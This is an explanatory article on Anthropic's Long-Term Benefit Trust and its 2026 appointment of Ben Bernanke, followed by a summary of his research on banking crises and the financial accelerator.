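# Why Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust chose former Fed chair Ben Bernanke

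## What is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and who chooses its members?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body of up to five trustees that elects most of the directors of Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude AI models. The trustees own no part of Anthropic and do not work for it. On 9 July 2026 they appointed Ben Bernanke, an unexpected choice to oversee an AI developer. He is an economist who chaired the US Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis and shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics for research on banks and financial crises.

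### Anthropic as a public benefit corporation

Anthropic (2026) describes itself as "an AI safety and research company". It trains large AI models, sells access to them, and researches how to make them reliable and steerable. It went public on 19 November 2026 (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story published by KSL the month before, gave an expected valuation of $1.5 trillion, which would make Anthropic the most valuable public benefit corporation on any stock market.

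A public benefit corporation is a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. The purpose in Anthropic's charter is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, states that directors are "required to balance" these interests. In the 2023 essay that introduced the Trust, Anthropic wrote that the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, "expressly permits" them to do so. Both descriptions are fair, because directors must take all the interests into account but can decide how much weight to give each. They may therefore accept a smaller profit for the public's sake without failing in their duty to stockholders.

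Suppose a new model would bring in revenue at once, but its safety tests are unfinished. After weighing the interests involved, the directors of a public benefit corporation may hold the model back, or they may conclude that the risk is small and release it. The phrase "wiggle room" in the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) seems about right for this kind of duty.

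In the 2023 essay, Anthropic pointed out another weakness. The legal form changes what directors may consider, but not who can hold them to account. Only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors. Members of the public harmed by one of Anthropic's models and workers whose jobs disappear have no vote on the board. So directors who want to keep their seats still have a strong reason to put stockholders first.

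### Why Anthropic wanted a different kind of stockholder

The essay's argument for addressing this rests on externalities, which are costs or benefits that a transaction creates for people outside it. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a company over price and terms, but the general public mostly cannot. The larger the costs to outsiders, the less ordinary corporate governance can be expected to protect them, and Anthropic expected AI's externalities to be unusually large. The risks it listed ranged from national security and "large-scale economic disruption" to threats to humanity as a whole, and it also listed large benefits to health and safety.

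The essay's examples of externalities include pollution from factories and "systemic financial risk from banks". The second is relevant to Ben Bernanke, the former Fed chair who joined the Trust three years later. Systemic risk is the risk that one failure, or many failures with a common cause, stops a whole system from working. Suppose every shop in a town takes card payments through the same company. If that company's computers fail, none of the shops can sell much, however well run they are, and no shopkeeper could have seen the danger by looking at their own books. Banks can fail together in a similar way, and people who never dealt with those banks bear part of the cost.

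Because only stockholders can hire and fire directors, Anthropic tried to give the public a voice by creating a stockholder, the Trust, with no interest in the share price. The company's first investment documents, in 2021, included an early version called the Long-Term Benefit Committee, which was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic spent the time in between revising the legal design and looking for trustees, then set up the present Trust in 2023, when it closed its third large funding round.

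### What the Trust holds and what it does

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes the trust's legal design, which the three helped draft as the company's outside counsel. Most trusts manage property for particular people, such as a fund that pays for a grandchild's education. This one is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows, and it has a purpose instead of beneficiaries. That purpose mirrors the company's own and requires trustees to use their powers so that Anthropic combines the pursuit of profit with its mission and with the interests of those it affects. The trust has five seats for voting trustees. A Delaware trust institution also serves as administrative trustee, with a narrow role that keeps the trust under Delaware law.

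The Trust's power comes from its Class T shares, a class of Anthropic stock that nobody else holds. These shares carry the right to elect and remove certain directors. According to the registration statement, they have no economic rights, so the Trust doesn't gain or lose money when Anthropic's value changes. They also carry no votes on general shareholder business, where a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the vote.

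Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or as the company raised more money. Anthropic promised in 2023 that the Trust would elect a majority of the board within four years. In April 2026, the trustees appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to the board, which by then had seven seats. Anthropic announced that his appointment gave directors chosen by the Trust a majority.

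The directors chosen by the Trust did not outnumber the others for long. One of the four, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October 2026, when loops (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, reviewed the company's charter in *Anthropic's corporate structure*. Common shareholders had elected two directors, the siblings Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Daniela Amodei, its president. Holders of preferred shares had elected one. The Trust's directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the charter lets the chief executive break a tie. The Trust is entitled to a majority of the seats, but the trustees must fill them for its directors to have a majority of the votes.

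Besides electing directors, the trustees advise the board and the company's leadership on "critical decisions", especially those involving AI's risks and effects on society, according to Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment. The registration statement, as cited in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), gives the Trust and its trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. This matches the 2023 essay, in which Anthropic expected the Trust to focus on extreme events and leave ordinary commercial decisions alone. Its example was making sure that executives have reason to test future models for catastrophic risks, even when that means a rival gets to market first.

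The charter also entitles the Trust to advance notice of certain major actions. According to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, the Trust can block important decisions. Anthropic and its lawyers describe only a right to advance notice. Under their description, a trustee who objects to a decision has to work through the directors.

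Trustees serve one-year terms. Morley and his co-authors say the short term is meant to make trustees re-evaluate one another often. Terms are clearly renewable, since the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, has served from the beginning. Anthropic pays trustees for their service but did not give the amount in its July announcement. Trustees hold no equity and take no share of profits, which is what the company means by "financially disinterested". The phrase does not cover other ties a trustee might have to the company or its founders.

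### How someone becomes a trustee

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after what the company called a year-long search and interview process. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post from the Trust's early period, quotes a news report that says the company's executives chose them, looking for expertise in three fields. The two accounts barely conflict, since the Amodeis are both executives and directors. In both, the people the Trust was meant to oversee selected its first members.

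Since then, the sitting trustees have elected new ones. Morley and his co-authors compare this to how the board of a non-profit hospital chooses its own new members. Under the Trust's rules, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about any appointment and consider their views. Anthropic summarizes this process in its announcements by saying that existing trustees select new ones "in consultation with the company".

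The lawyers describe the consultation as a duty to listen, and they mention no vote or veto for the company. However, the full trust agreement was still unpublished in early October 2026, so the published description is the best guide available but could be incomplete. According to the LessWrong analysis, the agreement might contain further rules on selection, and a separate voting agreement, also unpublished at that time, might constrain the Trust's choice of directors.

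In July 2026, the three trustees in office were Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Under the procedure, the decision to appoint Bernanke was theirs. Dario Amodei, as chief executive, had a right to be heard before they made it, and so did the five other directors, three of whom the Trust had elected. Anthropic did not say in its announcement who first suggested Bernanke, or whether anyone at the company argued for or against appointing him.

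Press reports tend to say that Anthropic appoints the trustees, though the company has no vote. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic adds ex-Fed chair Bernanke to its AI trust*, writes that Anthropic appointed Bernanke. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, writes that Anthropic named the next trustee in October. The simplification is understandable, because Anthropic announces the appointments on its own website with warm words from its president.

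Kahn describes trustees as "independent of management and investors", and Anthropic uses nearly the same phrase. This is accurate about who pays the trustees and what they own, but management does have a part in choosing them. It chose the first group and has had a right to comment on every addition since.

### The trustees from 2023 to December 2026

Nine people have served on the Trust. The table gives the post each of them held on joining.

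| Trustee | Post on joining | Field | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Chief executive, Clinton Health Access Initiative | Global health | 2023 to present |
| Kanika Bahl | Chief executive, Evidence Action | Global development | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Zach Robinson | Interim chief executive, Effective Ventures US | Philanthropy | 2023 to January 2026 |
| Jason Matheny | Chief executive, RAND Corporation | Security and policy research | 2023 to December 2023 |
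| Paul Christiano | Founder, Alignment Research Center | AI safety research | 2023 to April 2024 |
| Richard Fontaine | Chief executive, Center for a New American Security | National security | June 2025 to present |
| Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar | President, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace | Law and governance | January to August 2026 |
| Ben Bernanke | Distinguished Fellow, Brookings Institution | Economics | July 2026 to present |
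| Christopher Stubbs | Professor of physics, Harvard University | Physics | October 2026 to present |

Going by these dates, at least one of the five seats has been empty since December 2023. Cuéllar left to take a job at Anthropic, and Kahn reported in October that one seat was still open after Stubbs joined.

Before July 2026, the Trust had members who knew global health, security, philanthropy and law, but nobody who had made a career of studying whole economies or supervising banks. This was a little odd, because the Trust's founding essay included economic disruption in its list of dangers. When Anthropic (2026) announced Cuéllar's appointment in January 2026, Shah spoke of AI "reshaping economies, security, and the balance of power between nations", but recommended Cuéllar for a background in law, governance and international affairs. Anthropic had similarly presented Fontaine, a national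 security specialist, as the answer to the growing overlap between AI and geopolitical risk. Each member appointed since Fontaine has brought a field that the Trust did not obviously have.

Since Christiano left, the Trust has also lacked a specialist in technical AI safety. Christiano was the only trustee who worked on it, and of the four people who have joined since, Cuéllar came closest, having co-led a working group on advanced AI models for the state of California. The registration statement of October 2026 still lists the trustees' expertise as AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise, the same four fields as in 2023, although by then the only AI safety specialist had left and an economist had joined. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". The roster supports this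 conclusion. By choosing Bernanke, the trustees filled the gap in economics but not the one in technical safety, which is arguably closer to the Trust's original concern.

### Ben Bernanke

Bernanke was born in Augusta, Georgia, in 1953 and grew up in Dillon, South Carolina. He earned a bachelor's degree from Harvard in 1975 and a doctorate from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1979. He taught at Stanford until 1985 and then at Princeton, where he chaired the economics department from 1996 to 2002. He joined the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors in August 2002, left in June 2005 to chair President George W. Bush's Council of Economic Advisers, and returned as Fed chairman on 1 February 2006. President Barack Obama nominated him for a second term, which the Senate approved in January 2010 by 70 votes to 30, then the narrowest margin for any Fed chair. He stepped down on 31 January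 2014 and became a fellow of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. He shared the 2022 Nobel Prize in economics with Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig for work he had done as an academic, much of it on the Great Depression.

The Federal Reserve, or the Fed, is the central bank of the United States. It sets interest rates, lends to banks in emergencies and supervises many of them. Most Americans notice the Fed through the cost of borrowing. When it raises its rate, banks pay more to borrow overnight, and a family taking out a car loan soon pays more too. Emergency lending and supervision are less visible in normal times, but they are the parts of the job closest to what the Trust might want from a former chairman.

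## What did the Trust and Anthropic say they wanted from Bernanke, and does the timing suggest more?

The trustees' deliberations are not public, and outsiders do not know who else they considered. The main first-hand evidence is a short announcement that Anthropic put on its website on 9 July 2026. It contains statements by Bernanke, Daniela Amodei and Neil Buddy Shah, along with a few paragraphs by the company. Of the three, only Shah had a vote on the appointment, so his statement is the closest to an explanation from the trustees.

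### The announcement of 9 July

Amodei gave the most practical reason. She said Bernanke's judgment would make Anthropic better at "anticipating and responding to how advanced AI affects workforces and economies". She also said that AI may affect the economy more than any other technology in modern history, and that Anthropic has a duty to understand those effects and act on them.

Anticipating AI's economic effects is a different job from responding to them. If Claude became good enough to handle most insurance claims, anticipating the effects would mean estimating how fast insurers would adopt it and whether their claims clerks would find other work. Anthropic would then have to decide how to respond, for example by warning governments early or releasing the model more slowly. An economist can help a good deal with the estimates, but the decision belongs to Anthropic's directors and managers,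 whom a trustee can advise.

Shah talked about experience and character. He said that Bernanke led the Fed for eight years and guided the country through its worst financial crisis in nearly a century with "expertise, independence, and sound judgment", which he called the standard the Trust looks for. He did not mention economics, a small departure from his earlier practice of citing an appointee's field. When Fontaine joined in June 2025, Shah pointed to "extensive national security experience", according to Anthropic, and he had also cited Cuéllar's field when recommending him. Shah may have thought a former Fed chair's knowledge of economics too obvious to mention. Still, he praised how Bernanke had run an institution, while the company's president talked about economics.

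In his own statement, Bernanke said that AI's potential and the range of possible outcomes are both enormous, and that the result will depend in part on "the institutions we build around it". He described Anthropic's governance as a unique structure meant "to try to ensure" that the benefits far outweigh the risks, and he promised to contribute in any way he could. He gave no opinion on jobs, banks or markets, and did not say he wanted the Trust to do anything differently.

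In the same announcement, Shah also said that the institutions built around AI will matter as much as the technology. Chris Liddell, a director elected by the Trust, had used almost the same words when he joined the board in February, five months earlier. Anthropic quoted him then as saying that the governance of transformative technologies "matters as much as the technologies themselves". They may simply agree, but companies usually draft or edit statements like these, and the repeated line looks like part of Anthropic's standard message. The wording is therefore better evidence of how the company and the Trust wanted to present the choice than of how the trustees made it.

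Anthropic itself added that Bernanke will "lend his insight" to its economic research and other work. Some outlets overstated this. Webull's *Former Fed Chair Bernanke Joins Anthropic’s AI Oversight Body* says he will "lead insight" into the research, a one-letter error that suggests he will direct it. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic called economic analysis Bernanke's primary contribution, but the company did not rank his contributions. Quartz also wrote that trustees are selected independently of management, although Anthropic mentions consultation with the company in the same announcement.

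### White-collar jobs and a possible bubble

Anthropic mentioned the 2008 crisis and Bernanke's research on banks, but only in describing his career. It did not ask him to examine how AI might destabilise banks or markets. It also didn't mention the AI investment boom or technical AI safety, the work of making models behave as their developers intend. The trustees' general brief, to advise on AI's "potential risks and societal impacts", is wide enough to include all of these. A company preparing to sell shares has little reason to bring up a bubble, so its silence is little evidence of what Bernanke will discuss in private.

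Several news summaries nevertheless say that Bernanke will deal with white-collar job losses and a possible bubble. For example, *伯南克加入Anthropic，负责监督信托机构*, a news flash from the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), says without giving a source that he will advise on AI's potential to replace white-collar work and on worries that heavy spending is feeding a financial bubble.

The Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经) went further in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic监督机构 将关注AI就业与金融风险* (2026), which credits the Financial Times and presents the concern about jobs and the boom's financial risks as Bernanke's own. On the same day, 金融界 repeated Yicai's version in *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic五人监管信托，聚焦AI就业与金融风险* (2026), an article labeled as AI-generated.

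None of the three quotes Bernanke on either subject. Singh, who covered the appointment for Reuters on 9 July, mentions neither. The claim therefore rests on a translated paraphrase of a Financial Times report. Bernanke may have said something like this to the newspaper, or a reporter may have described what such a trustee might advise on, and a later summary may have turned that description into a statement by Bernanke. Journalists expect him to take up white-collar jobs and a bubble, but there is no good evidence so far that he has said he will.

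### How commentators received the choice

*Anthropic puts the man who steered the Fed through 2008* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that supporters see trustees without a financial stake as a meaningful check, and think a name like Bernanke's makes them harder to ignore. If a former Fed chair resigned because the directors had dismissed a warning, the financial press would report it quickly and investors and regulators would want to know why, whereas few people would notice a little-known trustee's resignation. But this would only influence the directors if they believed Bernanke might go public, and he has not indicated whether he would.

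A commentator on the Chinese web portal NetEase (网易) argues that alignment researchers (specialists in getting AI systems to do what people intend) dominated AI governance in its early days, but that the risks have since become structural. For instance, trading algorithms could set off market anomalies. The commentator compares such systems to the opaque financial products behind the 2008 crisis, and values Bernanke for understanding how panic spreads through connected institutions. This is a good reason for wanting a scholar of financial crises on the Trust, but neither Shah nor Amodei offered it.

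The sceptics in The Next Web's account doubt that such arrangements restrain a company much. They point to OpenAI, whose non-profit board used its formal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to take him back within days under pressure from staff and investors. Bernanke's arrival does little to answer this objection, because it changes who holds the Trust's powers but not what those powers are.

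*诺贝尔经济学奖得主伯南克加入Anthropic，出任长期利益信托受托人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅网), notes that none of the four trustees was an AI technologist. It treats this as deliberate, since the trustees' job is to weigh humanity's long-term interests against commercial pressure. That describes the job fairly, but some of the hardest decisions will depend on technical questions, such as whether a safety test would have caught a dangerous ability. A Trust without specialists has to get the answers from the company it oversees or seek outside advice.

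Huxiu also wrote that Bernanke had raised Anthropic's standing so much that little could now stop its stock market listing. Other writers also linked his appointment to the listing, mainly because of the timing.

### The six weeks before the appointment

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 28 May | Anthropic completes a $65 billion funding round at a valuation of $965 billion |
| 1 June | Anthropic submits a confidential draft of its registration statement to US regulators |
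| 12 June | The US government forces Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models |
| 1 July | The two models return |
| 9 July | The Trust appoints Bernanke |

Yellow's *Anthropic Submits Secret S-1, Eyes October IPO At Near-Trillion Valuation* (2026) gives the first two dates. A confidential draft lets the Securities and Exchange Commission review a company's documents before the public sees them. When Anthropic announced the filing, it said only that the filing gave it the option to go public after the review, and that it had not yet set a price or a number of shares. Outside reports put the expected listing in October.

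The withdrawal was more hostile. The legal publication Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the Commerce Department had used export controls to force the models, Mythos and Fable, off the market. A Wallstreetcn article by 杨, *前美联储主席伯南克加入Anthropic治理机构，参与监督AI风险与公共利益*, traces the dispute to the administration's concerns about the models' cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic was also in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over the use of its models.

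Bernanke's appointment therefore came 38 days after the draft filing and eight days after the models returned. Both intervals are short, but Anthropic was growing so fast and had so many disputes in 2026 that almost any appointment would have fallen close to an important event. To judge whether the timing is meaningful, we need to work out what we would expect to see if each explanation were true, then check whether it happened.

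### A gap in economics

The simplest explanation is that the Trust needed an economist. It had never had one, and each of its recent appointments had added expertise in a new field.

The Trust also had empty seats long before the events of June. In July, 杨 reported that Anthropic planned to add one more trustee after Bernanke. The Trust appears to have been slowly filling its seats, which it would have had reason to do with or without a listing.

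But the gap in economics explains why the trustees would want an economist better than it explains why they chose Bernanke. Amodei mentioned workforces first, while Bernanke is best known for research on banks and depressions. If the trustees had cared mainly about employment, one of the many economists who have spent their careers studying how new machines change jobs and wages would have been a more obvious choice. The trustees also left the older gap in technical AI safety unfilled, so either they weren't simply adding missing expertise or they ranked economics above safety.

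### A model of independence

Shah's statement suggests another reason, one that fits Bernanke in particular. A US president nominates the Fed's governors, but they set interest rates without taking the president's instructions. The usual argument for this is that a government facing an election would like cheap credit now, while the resulting higher inflation comes later. Anthropic's directors face a similar temptation, because a new model brings the company revenue at once, while any harm may come later and fall on other people.

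Somebody who has run a central bank has practice giving powerful people unwelcome advice while continuing to work with them. That experience would be useful to any trustee, on any subject. It would also explain why Shah and Bernanke both talked about institutions and said little about economics.

The evidence for this explanation is limited because nearly all of it comes from statements that Anthropic published, and most organisations praise the independence and judgment of the people they appoint to oversight bodies. The comparison with the Fed also makes the Trust's authority look greater than it is. Congress gave the Fed its powers by law, and the Fed can set an interest rate itself, while the trustees mostly have to act through directors. Even so, this explanation is the only one the Trust's chair gave, and it would be odd to dismiss it just because it is official.

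### Credibility before the listing

杨 thinks Anthropic may have used the appointment to show outsiders that its governance was sound before it went public, because the quality of its governance would directly affect the share sale. This argument has some merit, since people who buy Anthropic's shares have no say in choosing the trustees, who elect most of the directors. Most fund managers will know who Bernanke is, but few will have studied the Trust's legal documents, not all of which were public.

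The Trust's appointment of Liddell to the board earlier in the year, some months before the draft filing, adds some support. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) notes that he played a key role in taking General Motors public, which gave him experience of a huge listing. Investors did eventually raise questions about the structure. On the day of Anthropic's stock market debut, The Irish Times ran an article headlined *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026).

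The 38 days between the filing and the appointment are weak evidence that the listing influenced the choice. Anthropic's first search for trustees took about a year. If this one took even a few months, the trustees were discussing candidates well before the filing on 1 June. The listing may still have been a factor, since the company must have been planning it for some time too.

Anthropic's October prospectus also counts against the theory. Its opening pages, where a company puts what it most wants investors to read, include a list of the trustees' fields that Anthropic did not update to add economics. That would be a strange omission if Anthropic had wanted Bernanke mainly to reassure buyers of its shares.

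Anthropic's leaders gain from a higher share price, but the trustees do not. The company's leaders can meet candidates before they become trustees, as Fontaine mentioned conversations with both Amodeis before joining in 2025. It is quite possible that the trustees wanted Bernanke for his judgment, not to help the listing, and that the company was delighted because his appointment would help it anyway.

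### Standing in Washington

The last explanation is that Anthropic needed friends in government. The government had just taken its best models off the market, and Bernanke had been appointed by a Republican president and kept on by a Democratic one. The Next Web sees the appointment, along with Anthropic's repeated meetings with senior officials, as part of a habit of seeking institutional weight. Liddell, a senior official in the first Trump administration, also fits this explanation. The trouble with the government mattered to investors too, and when the prospectus came out in October, Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) named the president in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*.

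This explanation has more problems than the others. Only 27 days passed between the forced withdrawal and the appointment, which is not much time to approach a candidate, consult the company's directors and agree on terms. The dispute was about cybersecurity and export controls, where Fontaine, a national security specialist, has more authority than a retired central banker. It is also unclear whether Bernanke would impress this White House, and Liddell would be the more natural person to send.

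The Next Web offers a narrower and more plausible explanation. Bank regulators were worried that Mythos could threaten the banking system, and the publication reads the choice of a crisis-era central banker as a bid for credibility on that issue. Bernanke used to run one of the world's main bank supervisors, and other bank supervisors would probably take his questions seriously. But nobody has produced evidence that the trustees discussed Mythos when they chose him, and Anthropic did not mention bank regulators in the announcement.

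### How the explanations compare

The vacancies, the lack of an economist, the dates, the three statements and the company's right to be consulted are all documented, but any account of motive is an inference. The need for an economist fits well with the wish for an independent figure, since together they explain why the trustees chose someone from economics and why that person was Bernanke. Neither explanation requires assumptions about what the trustees left unsaid.

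It was plainly convenient for Anthropic to have Bernanke in place before the listing, and the company's leaders almost certainly noticed. Any claim that this influenced any of the three trustees who voted would be a guess. Standing in Washington looks more like a possible benefit of the appointment than a reason for it.

We don't know when Bernanke was first approached, and that date would settle much of the question about timing. If it was before June, the forced withdrawal of the models cannot have prompted the choice, and the draft filing could have influenced it only as a plan. If it was in the second half of June, the less flattering explanations would deserve much more weight than they get here.

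## What did Bernanke find out about financial crises?

Bernanke became known as a scholar for explaining why some recessions turn into depressions. He argued that when banks fail and borrowers go broke, lending breaks down, which makes a recession deeper and longer. Few other people who have run a large public institution could have offered the Trust similar expertise.

### The older account of the Great Depression

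When Bernanke was a graduate student in the late 1970s, the leading explanation of the Depression in the United States came from a 1963 book by the economists Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz. They blamed the collapse of 1929 to 1933 on a sharp fall in the money supply, roughly the cash people hold plus their bank deposits. Nearly 40% of the country's 25,000 banks failed or merged in those years, and frightened customers withdrew their deposits in cash.

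Withdrawals shrink the money supply because banks keep only part of their deposits in reserve. Suppose they hold $10 of reserves for every $100 of deposits. If customers withdraw $10 and keep it at home, the banks lose the reserves behind $100 of deposits. They have to call in loans until the public has $10 more in cash and $100 less in the bank. The Fed could have made up the loss by creating money, and Friedman and Schwartz blamed it for not doing so.

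In his Nobel Prize lecture, *Banking, Credit, and Economic Fluctuations*, Bernanke (2022) said he finds much of Friedman and Schwartz's account persuasive but that it left out half of what banks do. Deposits are what a bank owes and loans are much of what it owns, so a run damages both. Friedman and Schwartz wrote only about the lost money and the losses of bank shareholders.

Their account also didn't easily explain why the slump lasted so long. Monetarists usually argue that wages and prices adjust to a smaller money supply within a few years, and that employment should then recover. But US unemployment stayed above 10% until the end of the 1930s.

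### What a bank failure destroys

*Non-Monetary Effects of the Financial Crisis* (Bernanke, 1983) starts from a simple picture of lending, in which some borrowers have good projects and others look just like them but will waste the money and default. A bank's useful work is telling the two apart, and it gets better at this by dealing with the same customers for years. Bernanke called the cost of getting money from savers to good borrowers the "cost of credit intermediation." It includes the expense of checking and monitoring borrowers and the losses on bad loans.

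A hardware shop, for example, might have borrowed from the same small-town bank for 15 years. The banker knows that the owner is always short of cash in winter and always pays by June. If the bank fails, that knowledge is lost. A bank in the next county sees a stranger with falling sales, and either charges more or refuses to lend. The shop then orders less stock, although its owner is as reliable as before. Many American towns were exposed to this kind of loss because legal restrictions on bank branches left them dependent on a few small local banks.

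The banks that survived also cut their lending, because they feared runs and wanted assets they could sell at once. In 1929 the larger banks had about 85 cents in loans for every dollar of deposits, and by January 1933 they had 58 cents.

Meanwhile, prices fell but debts didn't, and debt payments rose from 9% of national income in 1929 to almost 20% in 1932–33. In a survey of 22 cities at the start of 1934, the share of mortgaged owner-occupied homes in default ranged from 21% in Richmond to 62% in Cleveland. People who have lost most of what they own have little collateral to offer, so lenders turn away even honest borrowers with good projects. The safest borrowers could still get loans at low interest rates, but many others could hardly borrow at all. The gap between interest rates on medium-grade corporate bonds and on US government bonds widened from 2.5 percentage points in 1929–30 to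 nearly 8 in mid-1932.

Bernanke thought this hurt the economy mainly by reducing demand. Most large companies had enough cash to keep producing, so the country had not lost much of its capacity. But households, farmers and small firms that could no longer borrow on reasonable terms bought less.

### The data and the size of the effect

Bernanke used monthly figures from January 1919 to December 1941, and their timing suggests a link between bank failures and the contraction of credit. By October 1930, industrial production had already fallen by 25%, while bank credit had hardly shrunk. The first wave of bank failures began the next month, and so did a long contraction of credit. In October 1931, the worst month for failures before the government closed all the banks in March 1933, the net reduction in bank loans equalled 31% of that month's personal income.

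To separate the effects of credit and money, Bernanke first estimated how much of the fall in output the money supply could explain by itself. He predicted each month's money growth from the previous four months' growth in money, prices and industrial production, and treated any difference from the prediction as a shock. He then related industrial production to these shocks, and did the same with unexpected changes in prices. When he used the equations to simulate output from mid-1930 to March 1933, they reproduced no more than half of the actual fall.

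Next he added two measures of financial trouble, the deposits of failing banks and the debts of failing businesses. This cut the mean squared error of the simulations by about half. Taken at face value, his coefficients imply that a $100 million rise in the deposits of failing banks, adjusted for prices, lowered industrial production growth by about 0.9 percentage points in the same month and 0.4 points in the next. Between October and December 1930, the deposits of banks that failed each month rose from about $20 million to $372 million.

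When Bernanke used the gap between bond rates to measure financial trouble, the error fell by 90 to 95%. The drop is less impressive than it sounds because investors set bond prices partly by guessing where the economy is heading.

Bernanke also estimated that the damage lasted about five years, from the beginning of 1931 to the end of 1935, because lenders had to rebuild relationships and borrowers had to pay down debts. In a survey covering 1933 to 1938, 30% of the smallest manufacturers that normally relied on banks reported that a bank had refused or restricted credit, compared with 3% of the largest. Life insurers' new mortgage loans fell from $525 million in 1929 to $10 million in 1933.

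Bernanke did not claim to have explained the whole Depression. His theory does not explain how it began in 1929, more than a year before the first banking crisis.

### Did banks sink the economy, or the economy the banks?

Falling demand also makes banks fail, so it is hard to tell whether bank failures deepened the slump or resulted from it. If people stop buying, firms miss their loan payments and the banks that lent to them go under. Failures tended to come before falls in output, but that doesn't show which caused which, since depositors may run because they see bad times coming.

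Bernanke accepted that he might not convince "the determined skeptic". His main reply was that particular runs had causes with little connection to American factory output. These included a scandal at the Bank of the United States, a private bank that failed in December 1930, and the collapse of Austria's Kreditanstalt the following year. He also noted that earlier recessions had not always brought banking crises. The argument is fair but incomplete, because a scandal can explain why a run started in a particular week but not why so many banks were weak enough to fail.

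Canada had a severe depression with no serious danger of bank runs, which shows that an economy can decline sharply without mass bank failures. But Bernanke noted that Canadian lenders also lent less as their borrowers went broke, which supports the part of his theory about debtors.

The economic historian Charles Kindleberger objected that Bernanke had neglected prices and exchange rates. In a letter to Bernanke, published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking in *Bernanke v Kindleberger*, he attributed much of the financial trouble of late 1931 to the rise of the dollar after September, when the pound fell from $4.86 to $3.25. He was right that Bernanke gave exchange rates only a small role, but Bernanke did use falling prices to explain why debts became so heavy.

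Bernanke went on to do extensive work on the gold standard, the system that tied currencies to gold and to one another. In a later survey of research on the Depression, he concluded that comparisons between countries had "greatly strengthened" the case for monetary shocks as a major cause. He also found evidence in these comparisons that financial crises were one way those shocks harmed economies. This brought him closer to Friedman and Schwartz than readers of his 1983 paper might expect.

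*Ben Bernanke*, a post on the blog The Money Illusion, makes a different criticism. It treats the 1983 paper as evidence that falling total spending caused the Depression, not banking crises, and relies on a passage where Bernanke doubts that the country had lost much productive capacity. But he went on to argue that the credit squeeze was one of the reasons spending fell, so the passage doesn't support such a sharp contrast between spending and banking crises.

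The best evidence since then comes from comparing places and firms within the United States, where national figures for money are the same for everyone. In the Nobel lecture, Bernanke listed several such studies:

- Lee and Mezzanotti (2014) found that when local banks got into trouble, industries that depended on outside finance lost more jobs than other industries in the same cities.
- Benmelech, Frydman and Papanikolaou (2019) compared large firms that needed to raise money at different times, for example because old debt was falling due. Local bank failures made it harder for them to get credit, and they cut employment significantly.
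- Cohen, Hachem and Richardson (2016) found that bank closures hurt most in areas where lending relied on long relationships, which is just what the theory about lost knowledge predicts.

These studies make it hard to believe that bank failures were only a symptom of the national collapse. They provide less evidence on how much of the collapse came from the loss of credit and how much from the fall in the money supply, because a bank failure reduces both at once. Bernanke said in the lecture that economists still need to measure the two contributions more precisely.

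### The financial accelerator

Bernanke's 1983 paper was about the Great Depression. With Mark Gertler, and later also with Simon Gilchrist, he worked out how a milder version of the same process could operate in ordinary recessions. In this process, which they called the financial accelerator, a downturn lowers asset values, which weakens borrowers, tightens credit and so deepens the downturn.

It depends on net worth, which is what a borrower owns minus what they owe. An example in the Nobel lecture shows why lenders care about it. An entrepreneur needs 1 unit of money for a project that pays 16 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The chance of success is one half if the entrepreneur works hard and one quarter if they don't. Working hard is equivalent to losing 3 for the entrepreneur, and the lender cannot see whether they do it. The lender must get back 4, on average, for each unit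 lent.

Suppose the entrepreneur puts in *w* and borrows the rest. A lender who just breaks even can let the entrepreneur keep 8 + 8*w* after a success. Hard work raises the chance of success by a quarter, so it is worth 2 + 2*w* to the entrepreneur. That covers the cost of 3 only if *w* is at least 0.5. Someone with 0.6 will therefore get a loan, while someone with 0.4 and the same project will not, even though the project is worth more than it costs. If a fall in house prices reduces the first person's savings from 0.6 to 0.4, the economy loses a good project.

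Debt makes net worth very sensitive to asset prices. Suppose a firm has assets of 100, debt of 80 and net worth of 20, and its lenders limit its assets to five times its net worth. If the value of its assets falls by 10%, its net worth halves to 10, which lowers the limit on its assets from 100 to 50.

| Stage | Assets | Debt | Net worth | Assets ÷ net worth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 100 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
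| After asset values fall 10% | 90 | 80 | 10 | 9 |
| After the firm sells assets to repay debt | 50 | 40 | 10 | 5 |

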